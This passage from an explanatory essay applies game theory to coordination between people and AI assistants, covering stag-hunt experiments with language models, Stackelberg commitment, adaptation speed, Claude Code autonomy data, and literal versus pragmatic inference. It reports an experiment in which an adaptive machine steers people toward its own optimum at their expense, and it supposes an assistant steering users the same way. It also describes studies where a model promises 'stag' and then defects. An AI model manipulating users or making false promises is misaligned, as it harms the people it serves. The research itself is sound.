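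A model's choice can also depend on features of the game that should not matter, such as how the options are labelled. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, gave GPT-4o a stag hunt with options labelled A and B. When B meant hunting the stag, the model chose it every time if it answered at once and 95% of the time if it reasoned first. When A meant hunting the stag, the model chose hare 75% of the time if it answered at once and every time if it reasoned first.

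With reasoning, the model hunts the stag 95% of the time under one labelling of the options and never under the other, an average of 47.5%. A partner who knows these rates but not which labelling the model sees should therefore hunt hares in any game with a critical belief above 47.5%, which includes both of Affonso's stag hunts. Asking the model to reason made the stag a worse choice for the partner, since the average without reasoning was about 62%.

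GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. Affonso randomized both the labels and their order, which keeps such effects from distorting the averages but does not show whether they persist. Users rarely give an assistant options labelled A and B, but other small changes in wording could also move an assistant from one policy to another without the user noticing any difference.

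### Messages between models

Models often fail to reach the better equilibrium when they cannot communicate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four models played a stag hunt for three rounds. Each got 10 points if all four hunted the stag. Otherwise, those who hunted the stag got nothing, while a model that hunted hare got 3 points whatever the others did. Hunting the stag therefore scores more on average only if the chance that all three others do so is above 30%. If the three choose independently and are equally likely to hunt the stag, each must be more than about 67% likely to do so.

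The cooperation rate was zero when four different models played together and 52% when each group had two models from one family and two from another. The instructions did not mention families, so the models had no obvious way to tell which players were from their own family. A likelier explanation for the difference is that one cautious model is enough to make the hunt fail, and a group drawn from only two families is less likely to contain one.

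The groups of identical models that Liu and colleagues tested did much better, but their game was easier. Only three of the five players had to hunt the stag for the hunt to succeed, and hunting it was the better choice if each partner was at least about 39% likely to join. The models also chose in turn and could see the choices reported so far. A model was more likely to hunt the stag when more of the earlier speakers had reported doing so.

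Madmoun and Lahlou then let each model send one word to the whole group before choosing. The cooperation rate rose from zero to 97% in groups of four different models and from 52% to 100% in groups with two model families. A player who hunts hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, so Aumann's doubt about promises does not apply to this game. People responded similarly to messages in Cooper and colleagues' comparable game.

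*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used the same game to test what happens when messages are false or incomplete. Each condition had 20 groups of four different models, and each group played five rounds. In some groups, one member always announced "stag" and then hunted hares. In others, either each model saw messages from only two neighbours, or one model was central and the rest saw only its messages.

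| Condition | All four hunted the stag | Stag choices by members who were not set up to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone free to choose, all messages visible | 77% | 89% |
| One member always deceives | 0% | 50% |
| One member deceives about half the time | 12% | 61% |
| Models know they see only two neighbours' messages | 5% | 35% |
| Models see only two neighbours' messages but do not know it | 100% | 100% |
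| Models know that most see only the central player's message | 0% | 24% |
| Most see only the central player's message but do not know it | 80% | 88% |

The zero in the second row follows from the rules, because the hunt needs all four members. The other members' reaction is more informative. After one broken promise, they hunted the stag 43% of the time in the second round, down from 98% in the first.

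Of the original four models, Mixtral and DeepSeek nearly always responded by giving up the stag for good, while Qwen and Llama usually went back to it. As a result, Qwen and Llama earned only 0.45 points per round, while the other two earned 2.42. El Mir and colleagues describe these as stable types, but their results for GPT-4o raise doubts. It gave up the stag for good every time in groups of four, but in fewer than half of the trials in groups of five and six. Whether a model goes back to the stag may depend on the group as well as on the model.

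More surprisingly, models with a third of the messages hidden from them coordinated perfectly when they did not know this, and almost never when they did. El Mir and colleagues suggest that the warning makes a model uncertain about the players whose messages it cannot see, which would be a plain case of strategic uncertainty.

The versions without a warning also left out the number of players. Even when all messages were visible, and so no warning was needed, this shorter description raised group success from 70% to 100%. Part of the difference between knowing and not knowing therefore comes from other changes in the wording. Those changes probably don't explain all of it, because the fall from 100% to 5% is much larger than that rise.

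Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024, but El Mir and colleagues repeated their main tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the group. The payoffs also gave no player a reason to lie, so these experiments do not show whether models would make or believe false promises in a game that meets Aumann's condition.

### From first choices to lasting patterns

None of these experiments had a person and a language model play a repeated stag hunt. Dvorak and colleagues gave participants no feedback between games, and note that mistaken ideas about AI might disappear with repeated play. Atella-Suri and Kube used a single round, and the students in the guessing game learned the models' choices only at the end.

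Older experiments with simpler machines did use repeated games. In their review, Atella-Suri and Kube describe a 2018 study in which Crandall and colleagues showed that machines can sustain cooperation with people in such games if they have a suitable way to signal. The following year, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people cooperated more with programs than with other people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This difference disappeared when participants learned that their partner was a program.

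Adding machines to a group of people can improve or worsen coordination. Shirado and Christakis (2017) placed programs at the centre of a network of people who had to coordinate, and found that a moderate amount of randomness in the programs' choices improved coordination across the whole network. This resembles the role of errors in theories of stochastic stability. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) found that adding automated co-workers to teams increased coordination failures and lowered people's trust and effort, even when the automated co-workers were better at the task than the people.

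Affonso's repeated games give some idea of the partner a person would face today, because a repeated prisoner's dilemma can contain a stag hunt. In the standard version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each player chooses one of two plans for all ten rounds, either always defecting or reciprocating, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last choice. The total payoffs are as follows.

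| Totals over ten rounds (first player, second player) | Second player reciprocates | Second player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player reciprocates | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| First player always defects | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

In this table, both matching pairs are strict equilibria. A player who reciprocates with someone who always defects loses only 1 point, while a player who defects against a reciprocator gives up 16. The critical belief for reciprocating is therefore 1/17, or about 6%. Repetition makes mutual reciprocation much easier to justify than cooperation in most one-round stag hunts, because a mismatch that lasts one round out of ten loses few points.

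Some models come close to the reciprocal plan. Across Affonso's ten cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected, so a person who cooperates with it will usually get cooperation in return. GPT-5 Nano cooperated about 2% of the time after cooperation and 1% after defection, so a person's behaviour would make almost no difference to it. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly more cooperative after a defection than after cooperation, so a person who cooperated to encourage it to do the same would tend to get slightly less cooperation than one who defected.

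How a model reacts to a bad start could matter as much as its first choice. Suppose the stag hunt of Dvorak and colleagues is repeated, and both players see each other's choices after each round. The model begins by hunting the stag, and 30% of people begin by hunting hares. Say one of these people initially thinks the model is 40% likely to hunt the stag, and she holds this view as firmly as if she had seen it do so in four rounds out of ten. After $n$ rounds in which the model hunts the stag, her estimate is $(4+n)/(10+n)$. It passes one half after the third round, so she hunts the stag in the fourth.

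A model that keeps hunting the stag would then bring nearly everyone to the better equilibrium after a few rounds with a payoff of 1. If the model instead gave up for good after one failed hunt, as Mixtral and DeepSeek usually did after a broken promise, it would switch to hares in the second round. The cautious person would see her doubts confirmed and keep hunting hares. About 30% of pairs would stay at the worse equilibrium, although both models made the same first choice and faced the same people. Models might react less strongly to a failed hunt when no promise was broken, but testing this would require people and models to play together for more than one round.

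## Which side adapts and which side is fixed

If a model hunts the stag in every round whatever its partner does, the partner doesn't need to guess what the model predicts she will do. She only has to learn what it does and choose her best response. Many assistants are in roughly this position. After release, an assistant's way of reading instructions changes little until the next update, while users keep adjusting to it.

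### Commitment in the handover example

Game theorists model this situation as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader commits to a strategy, the follower observes it and chooses its own best response, and the leader chooses with that response in mind. The outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

Suppose the developers move first in Version 2 of the handover example. If they commit to an assistant that interprets, the woman does best to hand over, and both get 10. If they commit to a literal one, she dictates and both get 8. They therefore choose interpretation. "Dictate and literal" is still risk-dominant, but that no longer decides the outcome, because a woman who knows how the assistant reads her never hands a job to a literal one and so never risks the −12.

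The woman would choose the same pattern if she led. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that when the players share all their payoffs, as in Version 1, the best equilibrium is also each player's Stackelberg equilibrium. But a commitment can also lock in the worse pattern. If developers release a literal assistant, the woman does best to dictate, and handing over more often will not change how the assistant interprets her.

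She also has to believe that the assistant interprets. Suppose that she starts out as if she had already seen it interpret one job and misread two, which statisticians write as a Beta(1,2) prior. Once she has seen it interpret $n$ jobs and read $f$ jobs literally, her estimate of the chance of interpretation is

$$\frac{1+n}{3+n+f}.$$

The human's belief that the assistant will interpret, rather than read literally, starts at 1/3. Three interpretations in a row raise it to 2/3, her critical belief in Version 2, and a fourth raises it above that. For each literal reading she sees, she needs two more interpretations. In Version 1, a single interpretation is enough.

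If the assistant interprets everything, she gets this evidence even while she dictates, because it treats her steps as hints and spoils the job. This happens on four jobs before she starts handing over. If developers compared assistants by new users' results over ten jobs, this one would earn a total of 60 and a literal one 80. The interpreting assistant would catch up only at the twentieth job.

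An assistant that interprets handovers but follows dictated steps literally would spare her those losses. But dictating would teach her nothing about handovers, so her estimate would stay at 1/3. She would get 8 every time and might never find out that 10 was available. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, because nothing she observes contradicts her mistaken belief.

Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how many jobs are still to come. Suppose she thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the assistant would interpret every handover correctly and a 2/3 chance that it would misread every one. In Version 2, trying once has an expected payoff of about −4.7, which is 12.7 less than dictating. If the trial succeeds, she gains 2 on each later job, so the expected gain is 2/3 per later job. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if she has more than 19 further jobs for the assistant,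 or more than 7 in Version 1. An occasional user may be right to keep dictating.

The assistant can reduce how much a person loses if a trial goes wrong. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes people who start with an inaccurate idea of what a robot can do and revise it as they work together. The robot uses this model to decide when to take actions that reveal its capabilities. An assistant could similarly offer to work on a copy of the folder first. If the woman then lost only the job itself to a misreading, she would need 7 further jobs instead of 19.

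### How quickly the machine reacts

An assistant can be fixed, respond at once, or adapt at some speed in between, and experiments show that this speed can change the outcome. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025) describes a game in which a person moved a mouse, or a finger on a touchscreen, to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on an action by the machine that the person could not see. The machine had its own goal, which was neither aligned with the person's nor opposed to it.

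With $h$ for the person's action and $m$ for the machine's, the machine's cost was $\tfrac12 m^2 - hm + h^2$. For any given $h$, it is lowest when $m = h$. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the person's cost is $(h-1)^2 + m$. The outcome then depends on how the machine reacts:

| Machine's behaviour | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts very slowly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
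| Matches the person at once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Moves twice as far as the person | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the machine adapts slowly, the person settles on $h = 1$ while it hardly moves, and it then drifts to the same value, which is the Nash equilibrium. If the machine matches her at once, her cost is $(h-1)^2 + h$, which is lowest at one half. This makes her the leader, because she is choosing among the machine's best responses. If the machine moves twice as far as she does, her cost is $h^2 + 1$, so she does best to stay at zero, which is also the best outcome for the machine. In all three cases she makes the best choice available to her.

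Chasnov and colleagues found the same pattern in three experiments with 20 people each. In one, the machine lowered its cost step by step at one of seven speeds. People's actions were close to the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed and close to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, which was better for them, at the fastest. In another, the machine estimated how people would react to it and chose its best response to that estimate. Play then shifted towards a point where each side correctly anticipates the other's reactions, which left people better off and the machine worse off.

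In the remaining experiment, the machine varied how strongly it reacted to people, measured its own cost, and kept adjusting its policy to lower that cost. This moved people to the machine's optimum and left them worse off. The machine did not need to estimate what they wanted. If developers reward an assistant for something its users do not value, it could steer them in the same way, even if every choice they make is sensible.

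Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, repeated the speed comparison with people recruited online. They tested five speeds and games with one or two dimensions of movement, with 30 people for each version. Faster adaptation again shifted play from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. It lowered people's costs and left the AI's roughly constant.

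Another 30 people saw a map of the cost of nearby actions if the AI kept its current action. The map moved outcomes back towards the Nash equilibrium, probably because it encouraged people to treat the AI as fixed, although it would react. An interface that shows a user how today's assistant would handle each possible instruction might similarly lead her to adapt to the assistant instead of teaching it something better.

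These results follow partly from the design. At the slowest setting in Isa and colleagues' experiment, the AI held its Nash action, so anyone who made the best response would reach the Nash equilibrium. The experiments do show that people find such responses without seeing the machine's action or knowing its goal.

They do not show which of several Nash equilibria a pair would reach, because each game had only one. The handover example has two strict equilibria, and which one the pair reaches could depend on how quickly the assistant changes. If it changes slowly, the woman responds to its present habit and the pair stays where it is. If it starts interpreting soon after she starts handing over, she can lead it to the better pattern. In Version 2, it takes ten later jobs to make up for one misread handover, so if the assistant changes only after five misread handovers, she needs fifty.

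Weak evidence suggests that people do try to lead. In a stag hunt experiment described in *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making*, people took longer over their moves with a program that learned than with four programs that followed fixed rules. They may have been trying to guide the learning program towards hunting the stag, or they may have found it harder to predict.

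### Simulated stag hunt learners

Simulations can pair a committed player with a learner in a game with several equilibria. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 3 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. A lone stag hunter gets nothing and the partner gets 2. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner is more than 50% likely to hunt stag too, so risk dominance favors neither equilibrium.

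A program that learned to maximise its average reward stood for the AI. Two other programs stood for people, and both weighed losses more heavily than gains, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people do. One of these two programs learned by trial and error. The other was given the payoffs and chose its actions as if its partner would always make the best response to them.

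The informed program always hunted the stag because it calculated, as a Stackelberg leader would, that hunting the stag would bring a reward of 3 and hunting hares a reward of 1. In the game without memory, every learner paired with it came to hunt the stag too, but two AI learners paired with each other settled on hares. When those two could remember the last two rounds, they ended up hunting the stag about half the time.

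The result for two AI learners is less robust than it looks. They settled on hares in all three settings that Waldner and colleagues tried, but the settings differed only in how the simulated people judged gains and losses, so for them these were three runs of the same experiment. Both actions also earn 1.5 on average against a partner who chooses at random, so small details of the learning method could lead such a pair to either equilibrium.

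Commitment failed when the two sides committed to different options. In a game where each player preferred a different way of coordinating, the informed program got its preferred outcome against every learner. But when two informed programs played each other, each stuck to its own preferred option and both got nothing. The same would happen if an assistant always filed by date and its user always filed by supplier.

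A difference in learning speed can help even without full commitment. In *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination*, pairs with one fast and one slow learner hunted the stag together more often than pairs with two fast learners. Errors also helped. When the stag was worth four times as much as a hare, fast learners did best if, 20% to 30% of the time, each did the opposite of what it had chosen.

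The same paper describes an experiment in which 45 pairs of people played a version of this game without being told the payoffs. Both players hunted the stag in 56% of the 5,186 rounds and hares in 27%. The players could watch each other move towards one animal or the other, which the simulated learners could not do, so the results support the model only loosely.

### A steady human and an assistant that keeps up

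Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed their method for repeated assistance games so that the human seldom changes her plan and the assistant adapts quickly. The assistant runs a separate learning procedure for each action the human might take.

Their main lemma explains why this works. Over $T$ rounds, the pair's total shortfall is at most

$$R_{\text{plan}} + R_{\text{track}}(S) + \delta T.$$

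The shortfall is measured against $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. $R_{\text{plan}}$ is the shortfall that the human's plans would have if the assistant always played its part in them. $R_{\text{track}}(S)$ is what the assistant loses while catching up with $S$ changes of plan, and $\delta$ is the chance that the human changes plans more than $S$ times.

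The human changes her plan about $\sqrt{T}$ times, and the loss from tracking $S$ changes grows like $\sqrt{TS}$, which gives the rate of $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, she would change plans about 100 times in 10,000 rounds, and the pair would fall short by about 0.1 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two had agreed on a code for announcing each new plan, the assistant would not need to find it by trial and error, and the shortfall would be about 0.01 per round.

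The 63% figure comes from the difficulty of planning, not from the need to coordinate. Even with only ten goals, five instructions and five responses, there are more than 30 billion pairs of policies. Each instruction can trigger only one response, so the human and the assistant must choose which few combinations of instruction and response to make available. A new combination adds less if existing ones already serve the same goals. Fast algorithms can use these diminishing returns to secure 63% of the optimum.

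No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The limit holds even if a single planner chooses both policies.

A 63% guarantee is weak for equilibrium selection. In Version 1, it amounts to 6.3 out of 10, and a pair that stayed at "dictate and literal" forever would get 8, so the theorem doesn't rule out the worse pattern. However, an algorithm would easily find the better one in so small a game. The method also assumes the opposite of the usual arrangement, in which the assistant's policy stays the same for months and the user adapts.

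### Conventions left over from training

When an assistant is the fixed side, its training has already selected a convention, and self-play does this without any user. In the example with the red and blue buttons, self-play could end with either the straight code or the crossed one. Training scores would be perfect either way, so they would not show that a robot using the crossed code fails with a person who presses the matching button.

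Researchers try to avoid this by training the program with many different partners, so that it cannot rely on one partner's habits. This helps most when the program learns to identify which kind of partner it has. If half the partners use the straight code and half use the crossed one, a robot that cannot tell them apart succeeds half the time whatever it does. If it remembers the result of its first attempt, it can identify the partner's code and succeed from then on.

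An assistant trained to maximise its average score over many partners can also do badly with some of them. Suppose nine in ten training partners hand over and one dictates. In Version 1, an assistant that always interprets scores 9 on average but gets nothing with the partner that dictates. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, call this problem cooperative incompatibility. They look for partners that existing programs work badly with and train new programs to do better with them.

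In tests with *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen together, 130 participants preferred the resulting program to earlier ones on several measures, such as how well they understood its intentions. It also scored higher than the earlier programs, but that comparison paired them with unfamiliar programs and an imitation of a human player.

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, compared four kinds of partner for training a program to land a spacecraft with another player. One player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone. One kind of partner had human-like reaction delays and limited perception. Two kinds came from standard methods for producing a varied population, and the fourth learned together with the program. Simmons and colleagues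 then tested every program with partners it had not trained with.

| Training partners | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with partners of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed and limited in perception | 203 | 267 |
| Population that trains together | 278 | 243 |
| Saved versions of self-play programs | 280 | 233 |
| One partner that learns at the same time | 243 | 223 |

Only the programs trained with delayed partners did better when the kind of partner changed, but delayed partners were the hardest for every program to work with, so any change gave these programs easier partners. Variety in training partners mattered more than how the researchers produced it. When programs met the same unfamiliar partners, those trained with delayed partners did about as well as those from the two varied populations. They scored about 27 points more than programs that had learned with a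 single partner.

All of these partners were artificial. In a pilot with 20 people, the delayed partners played more like people than ordinary programs did, but were still clearly distinguishable from people. Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 people to test whether scores with unfamiliar programs predict scores with people.

### The model of the user as the selector

Another approach is to model how people behave and train the assistant to make the best response to that model. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for their Minecraft assistant, comparing eight models of the human builder, four of which appear here. A lower prediction error means the model predicted real players' actions better.

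| Model of the human builder | Prediction error | Share of house finished alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, trained by trial and error | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and were bad at predicting people's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combination of imitation and planning. Human participants rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

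The chosen model of the user was based on recordings of only five people in 18 building sessions, and an experienced player was helping in half of those sessions. The model could therefore reflect whatever division of labour those pairs had worked out. Because the assistant learns whichever convention suits the model, it could learn that division of labour too.

In the handover example, the outcome can depend on the recordings. Suppose developers record users who hand over 30% of their jobs and train an assistant on a user model that does the same. Interpreting then earns the assistant 3 on average and reading literally earns 5.6, so it learns to read literally. Real users who meet this assistant learn to dictate. If the developers record them again for the next version, they will see even fewer handovers, and training will favor literal reading even more. If the recorded share had been 50%,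 the same procedure would have led to the better pattern.

In this procedure, the assistant is fitted to past users, and future users then adapt to the assistant. Developers could avoid the trap by judging each candidate assistant on how well users do after adapting to it. This requires a model of how people learn, which is harder to build than a record of what they did.

People may also keep using a strategy they learned from a machine after the machine is gone. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes an experiment in which some people learned a task from machine players and then passed on what they had learned. Three generations after those first learners, people in these groups still chose more machine-like moves than people in all-human groups. The machine's strategy earned higher rewards, which gave people a reason to keep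 it, so the experiment does not show that they would keep an arbitrary convention for as long.

### What usage data show

Records of how people use AI agents give some evidence of whether users change how they work as they gain experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Approving each action keeps the user in control, as dictation does, while automatic approval is closer to a handover.

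*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (2026)*, an Anthropic study reprinted on the blog The Greek Courier, found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, and also interrupt the agent more. According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, the use of full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with around 750, and the interruption rate rose from 5% among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

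A user can interrupt an AI assistant more often without trusting it less. Someone who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, but someone who has turned approval off has to interrupt. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* therefore describes a change from reviewing every action to stepping in when needed.

The rise in automatic approval fits the idea that users become more confident as they see the agent do well, but it could also occur if no user ever changed their behavior. Suppose 20% of users approve automatically from the start, the rest never do, and the automatic approvers are 2.7 times as likely to keep using the agent for 750 sessions. They would then make up 40% of the users who reach that point. According to the study, part of the rise may reflect users adjusting the default settings to their preferences.

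Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate learning from differences in who keeps using the agent. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions per person. This sample is useful for describing how people use the agent, but it provides little evidence of how any one person's habits develop.

Usage data also don't measure the payoffs. A user who still approves every action after 750 sessions may be stuck in a worse pattern, or she may do work where a mistake would do serious harm. Anthropic's study concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. As evidence, it reports that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumping when new models came out. But the median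 run stayed at about 45 seconds.

Developers can also change the pattern directly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. The rate could mean that the agent's actions were nearly always fine or that users had stopped looking. It is also a better measure of single steps than of whole jobs. If each step had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a twenty-step job would be free of errors only 54% of the time.

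Auto mode, which lets the agent work for longer without asking, is now the default on several plans. New users therefore cannot get stuck simply because they never tried handing work over. But they bear the consequences of any early misreading before they have had a chance to judge how often misreadings happen. The change also makes later figures on automatic approval harder to interpret, because they will include everyone who never changed the settings.

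## How literally the assistant reads the person

The longer an assistant works without asking permission, the more it depends on what it can infer from the little its user has told or shown it. The right inference depends on whether she does her own part of the job exactly as she would alone or goes out of her way to make her wishes clear. The assistant can expect either, so its expectation and her behavior again have to match.

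### The ladder of responses

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) arranges the possible strategies in a sequence, each a response to the one before. This resembles level-$k$ theories, but the sequence starts with a person who ignores the assistant rather than a player who chooses at random.

1. The literal human pursues her goal as if the assistant were not there.
2. The literal assistant infers her goal on the assumption that she is a literal human.
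3. The pedagogic human chooses actions that help a literal assistant to infer her goal.
4. The pragmatic assistant infers her goal on the assumption that she is trying to teach it.

"Literal" has a weaker meaning here than in the handover example. This literal assistant works out a goal from the woman's actions, but it does not expect her to act for its benefit.

In Milli and Dragan's illustration, a robot watches a person walk somewhere and has to infer whether people may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal human takes either route equally often, and if it is forbidden she always takes the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her on the pavement. A literal robot then puts the probability that the grass is allowed at

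$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1}=\frac13.$$

A pedagogic human walks on the grass whenever it is allowed, because doing so shows the robot for certain that it is allowed. A pragmatic robot that sees her on the pavement therefore assigns zero probability to the grass being allowed.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human learns less than it could. After she takes the pavement, it still gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed, when it could have been certain that the grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot with a literal human infers too much. She takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed, and the robot then becomes certain that it is forbidden. Later evidence can correct the first robot's estimate but not the second's, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

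### Milli and Dragan's ranking

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs have the same order in every common-payoff game. Let $H_L$ and $H_P$ be the literal and pedagogic human, $A_L$ and $A_P$ the literal and pragmatic assistant, and $U$ their shared payoff. Then

$$U(H_P,A_P)\;\ge\;U(H_P,A_L)\;\ge\;U(H_L,A_L)\;\ge\;U(H_L,A_P).$$

The proof has one line for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic assistant is a best response to the pedagogic human, so with her it does at least as well as the literal assistant.
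2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal assistant as the literal human does, by definition.
3. The literal assistant is a best response to the literal human, so with her it does at least as well as the pragmatic assistant.

The second line requires the human only to improve on her earlier behaviour, not to make a best response, so it leaves room for ordinary human error.

Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal assistant may be safer to build, because a literal assistant with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pragmatic assistant with a literal human. But that comparison changes both the human and the assistant. A developer who doesn't know which kind of user to expect has to compare the two assistants with the same user, and the ranking of the four pairings doesn't settle which assistant is better overall. Suppose the pragmatic assistant scores 0.95 with a pedagogic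 user and 0.5 with a literal one, while the literal assistant scores 0.65 and 0.6. These payoffs fit the ranking, but the pragmatic assistant is the better choice if more than a quarter of users are pedagogic, because it gains 0.3 with each pedagogic user and loses only 0.1 with each literal one.

The ranking also makes the literal pair unstable whenever teaching helps a literal assistant at all, as it did in the paperclip example. Once the human teaches, the assistant gains by becoming pragmatic. Each change raises the shared payoff, so with finitely many policies, the changes must end at an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. The human has to change first, because if the assistant becomes pragmatic while she is still literal, the payoff falls or at best stays the same.

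### When teaching takes effort

The literal pair can be stable if teaching takes effort from the human that the assistant's reward doesn't include. Suppose the woman files a few documents for the auditors as an example, and the assistant does the rest. A correct folder is worth 1, and the effort of teaching subtracts $c$ from her payoff. The chance of a correct folder is 0.9 if she teaches and the assistant expects it, 0.7 if she teaches a literal assistant, 0.6 if both are literal, and 0.3 if a pragmatic assistant reads lessons into examples she chose without thinking.

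| Payoffs (human, assistant) | Pragmatic assistant | Literal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | $0.9-c$, 0.9 | $0.7-c$, 0.7 |
| Literal human | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6 |

With a literal assistant, teaching raises the chance of success by 0.1, so the literal pair is a strict equilibrium only if $c$ is above 0.1. With a pragmatic assistant, teaching raises it by 0.6, so the pragmatic pair is a strict equilibrium as long as $c$ is below 0.6. Between 0.1 and 0.6, both pairs are strict equilibria.

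The product of the deviation losses is $0.2\,(0.6-c)$ for the pair that teaches and learns and $0.3\,(c-0.1)$ for the literal pair. The two products are equal at $c=0.3$, so the pair that teaches and learns is risk-dominant below that value and the literal pair is risk-dominant above it. The woman's own preference switches at the same point as risk dominance, as it did with the cost of checking a folder.

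For much of this range, the assistant needs more confidence in her than she needs in it. At $c=0.2$, she should teach if she thinks the assistant is more than 20% likely to be pragmatic, but the assistant should be pragmatic only if it thinks she is more than 60% likely to teach.

### A simulated kitchen

Fisac and colleagues estimated how much a matched pair can gain from teaching. In their simulation, a person and a robot prepare a meal from spinach, tomatoes and bread. The person cannot or will not tell the robot which dish she wants. In one example she wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot doesn't learn enough from this, and they fail to make the soup. Given the same actions, a pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

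With four possible dishes, the chance of cooking the right one depended on how reliably the person chose the best action, measured by the payoff sensitivity $\beta$.

| Person's payoff sensitivity | Both literal | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| No errors | 71% | 100% |

At $\beta=5$, she would prefer the literal pair only if the effort of teaching outweighed about half the value of the meal. Teaching helps little when the person is very erratic, because the robot cannot tell a hint from a mistake.

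These figures come from simulated people who behaved exactly as the robot assumed. They correspond to the 0.9 and the 0.6 in the auditors' example. The simulations did not test the two mismatched pairs.

### Demonstrations by real people

Milli and Dragan tested all four pairs on behaviour that other researchers had recorded. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, asked 60 people to cross a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours could be safe or lose the player points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. All the participants knew the rules, and half just played for points. The others knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as well as their own.

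People who were teaching visited more of the safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and went back to tiles they had already crossed 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were not teaching. Despite the extra steps, they won about as many points themselves as the others did, which suggests a small $c$. A standard learning algorithm, which assumed that nobody was teaching, also inferred the rules better from the teachers' moves. So in this task, a literal human with a literal assistant had something to gain by starting to teach.

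Milli and Dragan had a literal and a pragmatic robot guess the rules from the recorded moves. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

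If these results held generally, the stable pair would be a pedagogic human with a literal assistant, which is a halfway stage on the ladder. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the pragmatic assistant makes a best response to actual people who teach, whereas this robot made its best response to a model of them.

### How people differ from the model

Milli and Dragan explain this by saying that people vary in how much they teach. The literal model described 89.7% of the participants who were only playing for points better than the pedagogic model did. The pedagogic model was the better description for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When they simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest did not, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

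In another model, each person mixes the two ways of acting. If everyone mixed them equally, which was the best single setting, the pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate. When each simulated person had the mixture that best fitted a real participant, accuracy again dropped to 90%.

Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this explains only part of the result. Even at 90%, the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan's case for literal robots depends mainly on these departures.

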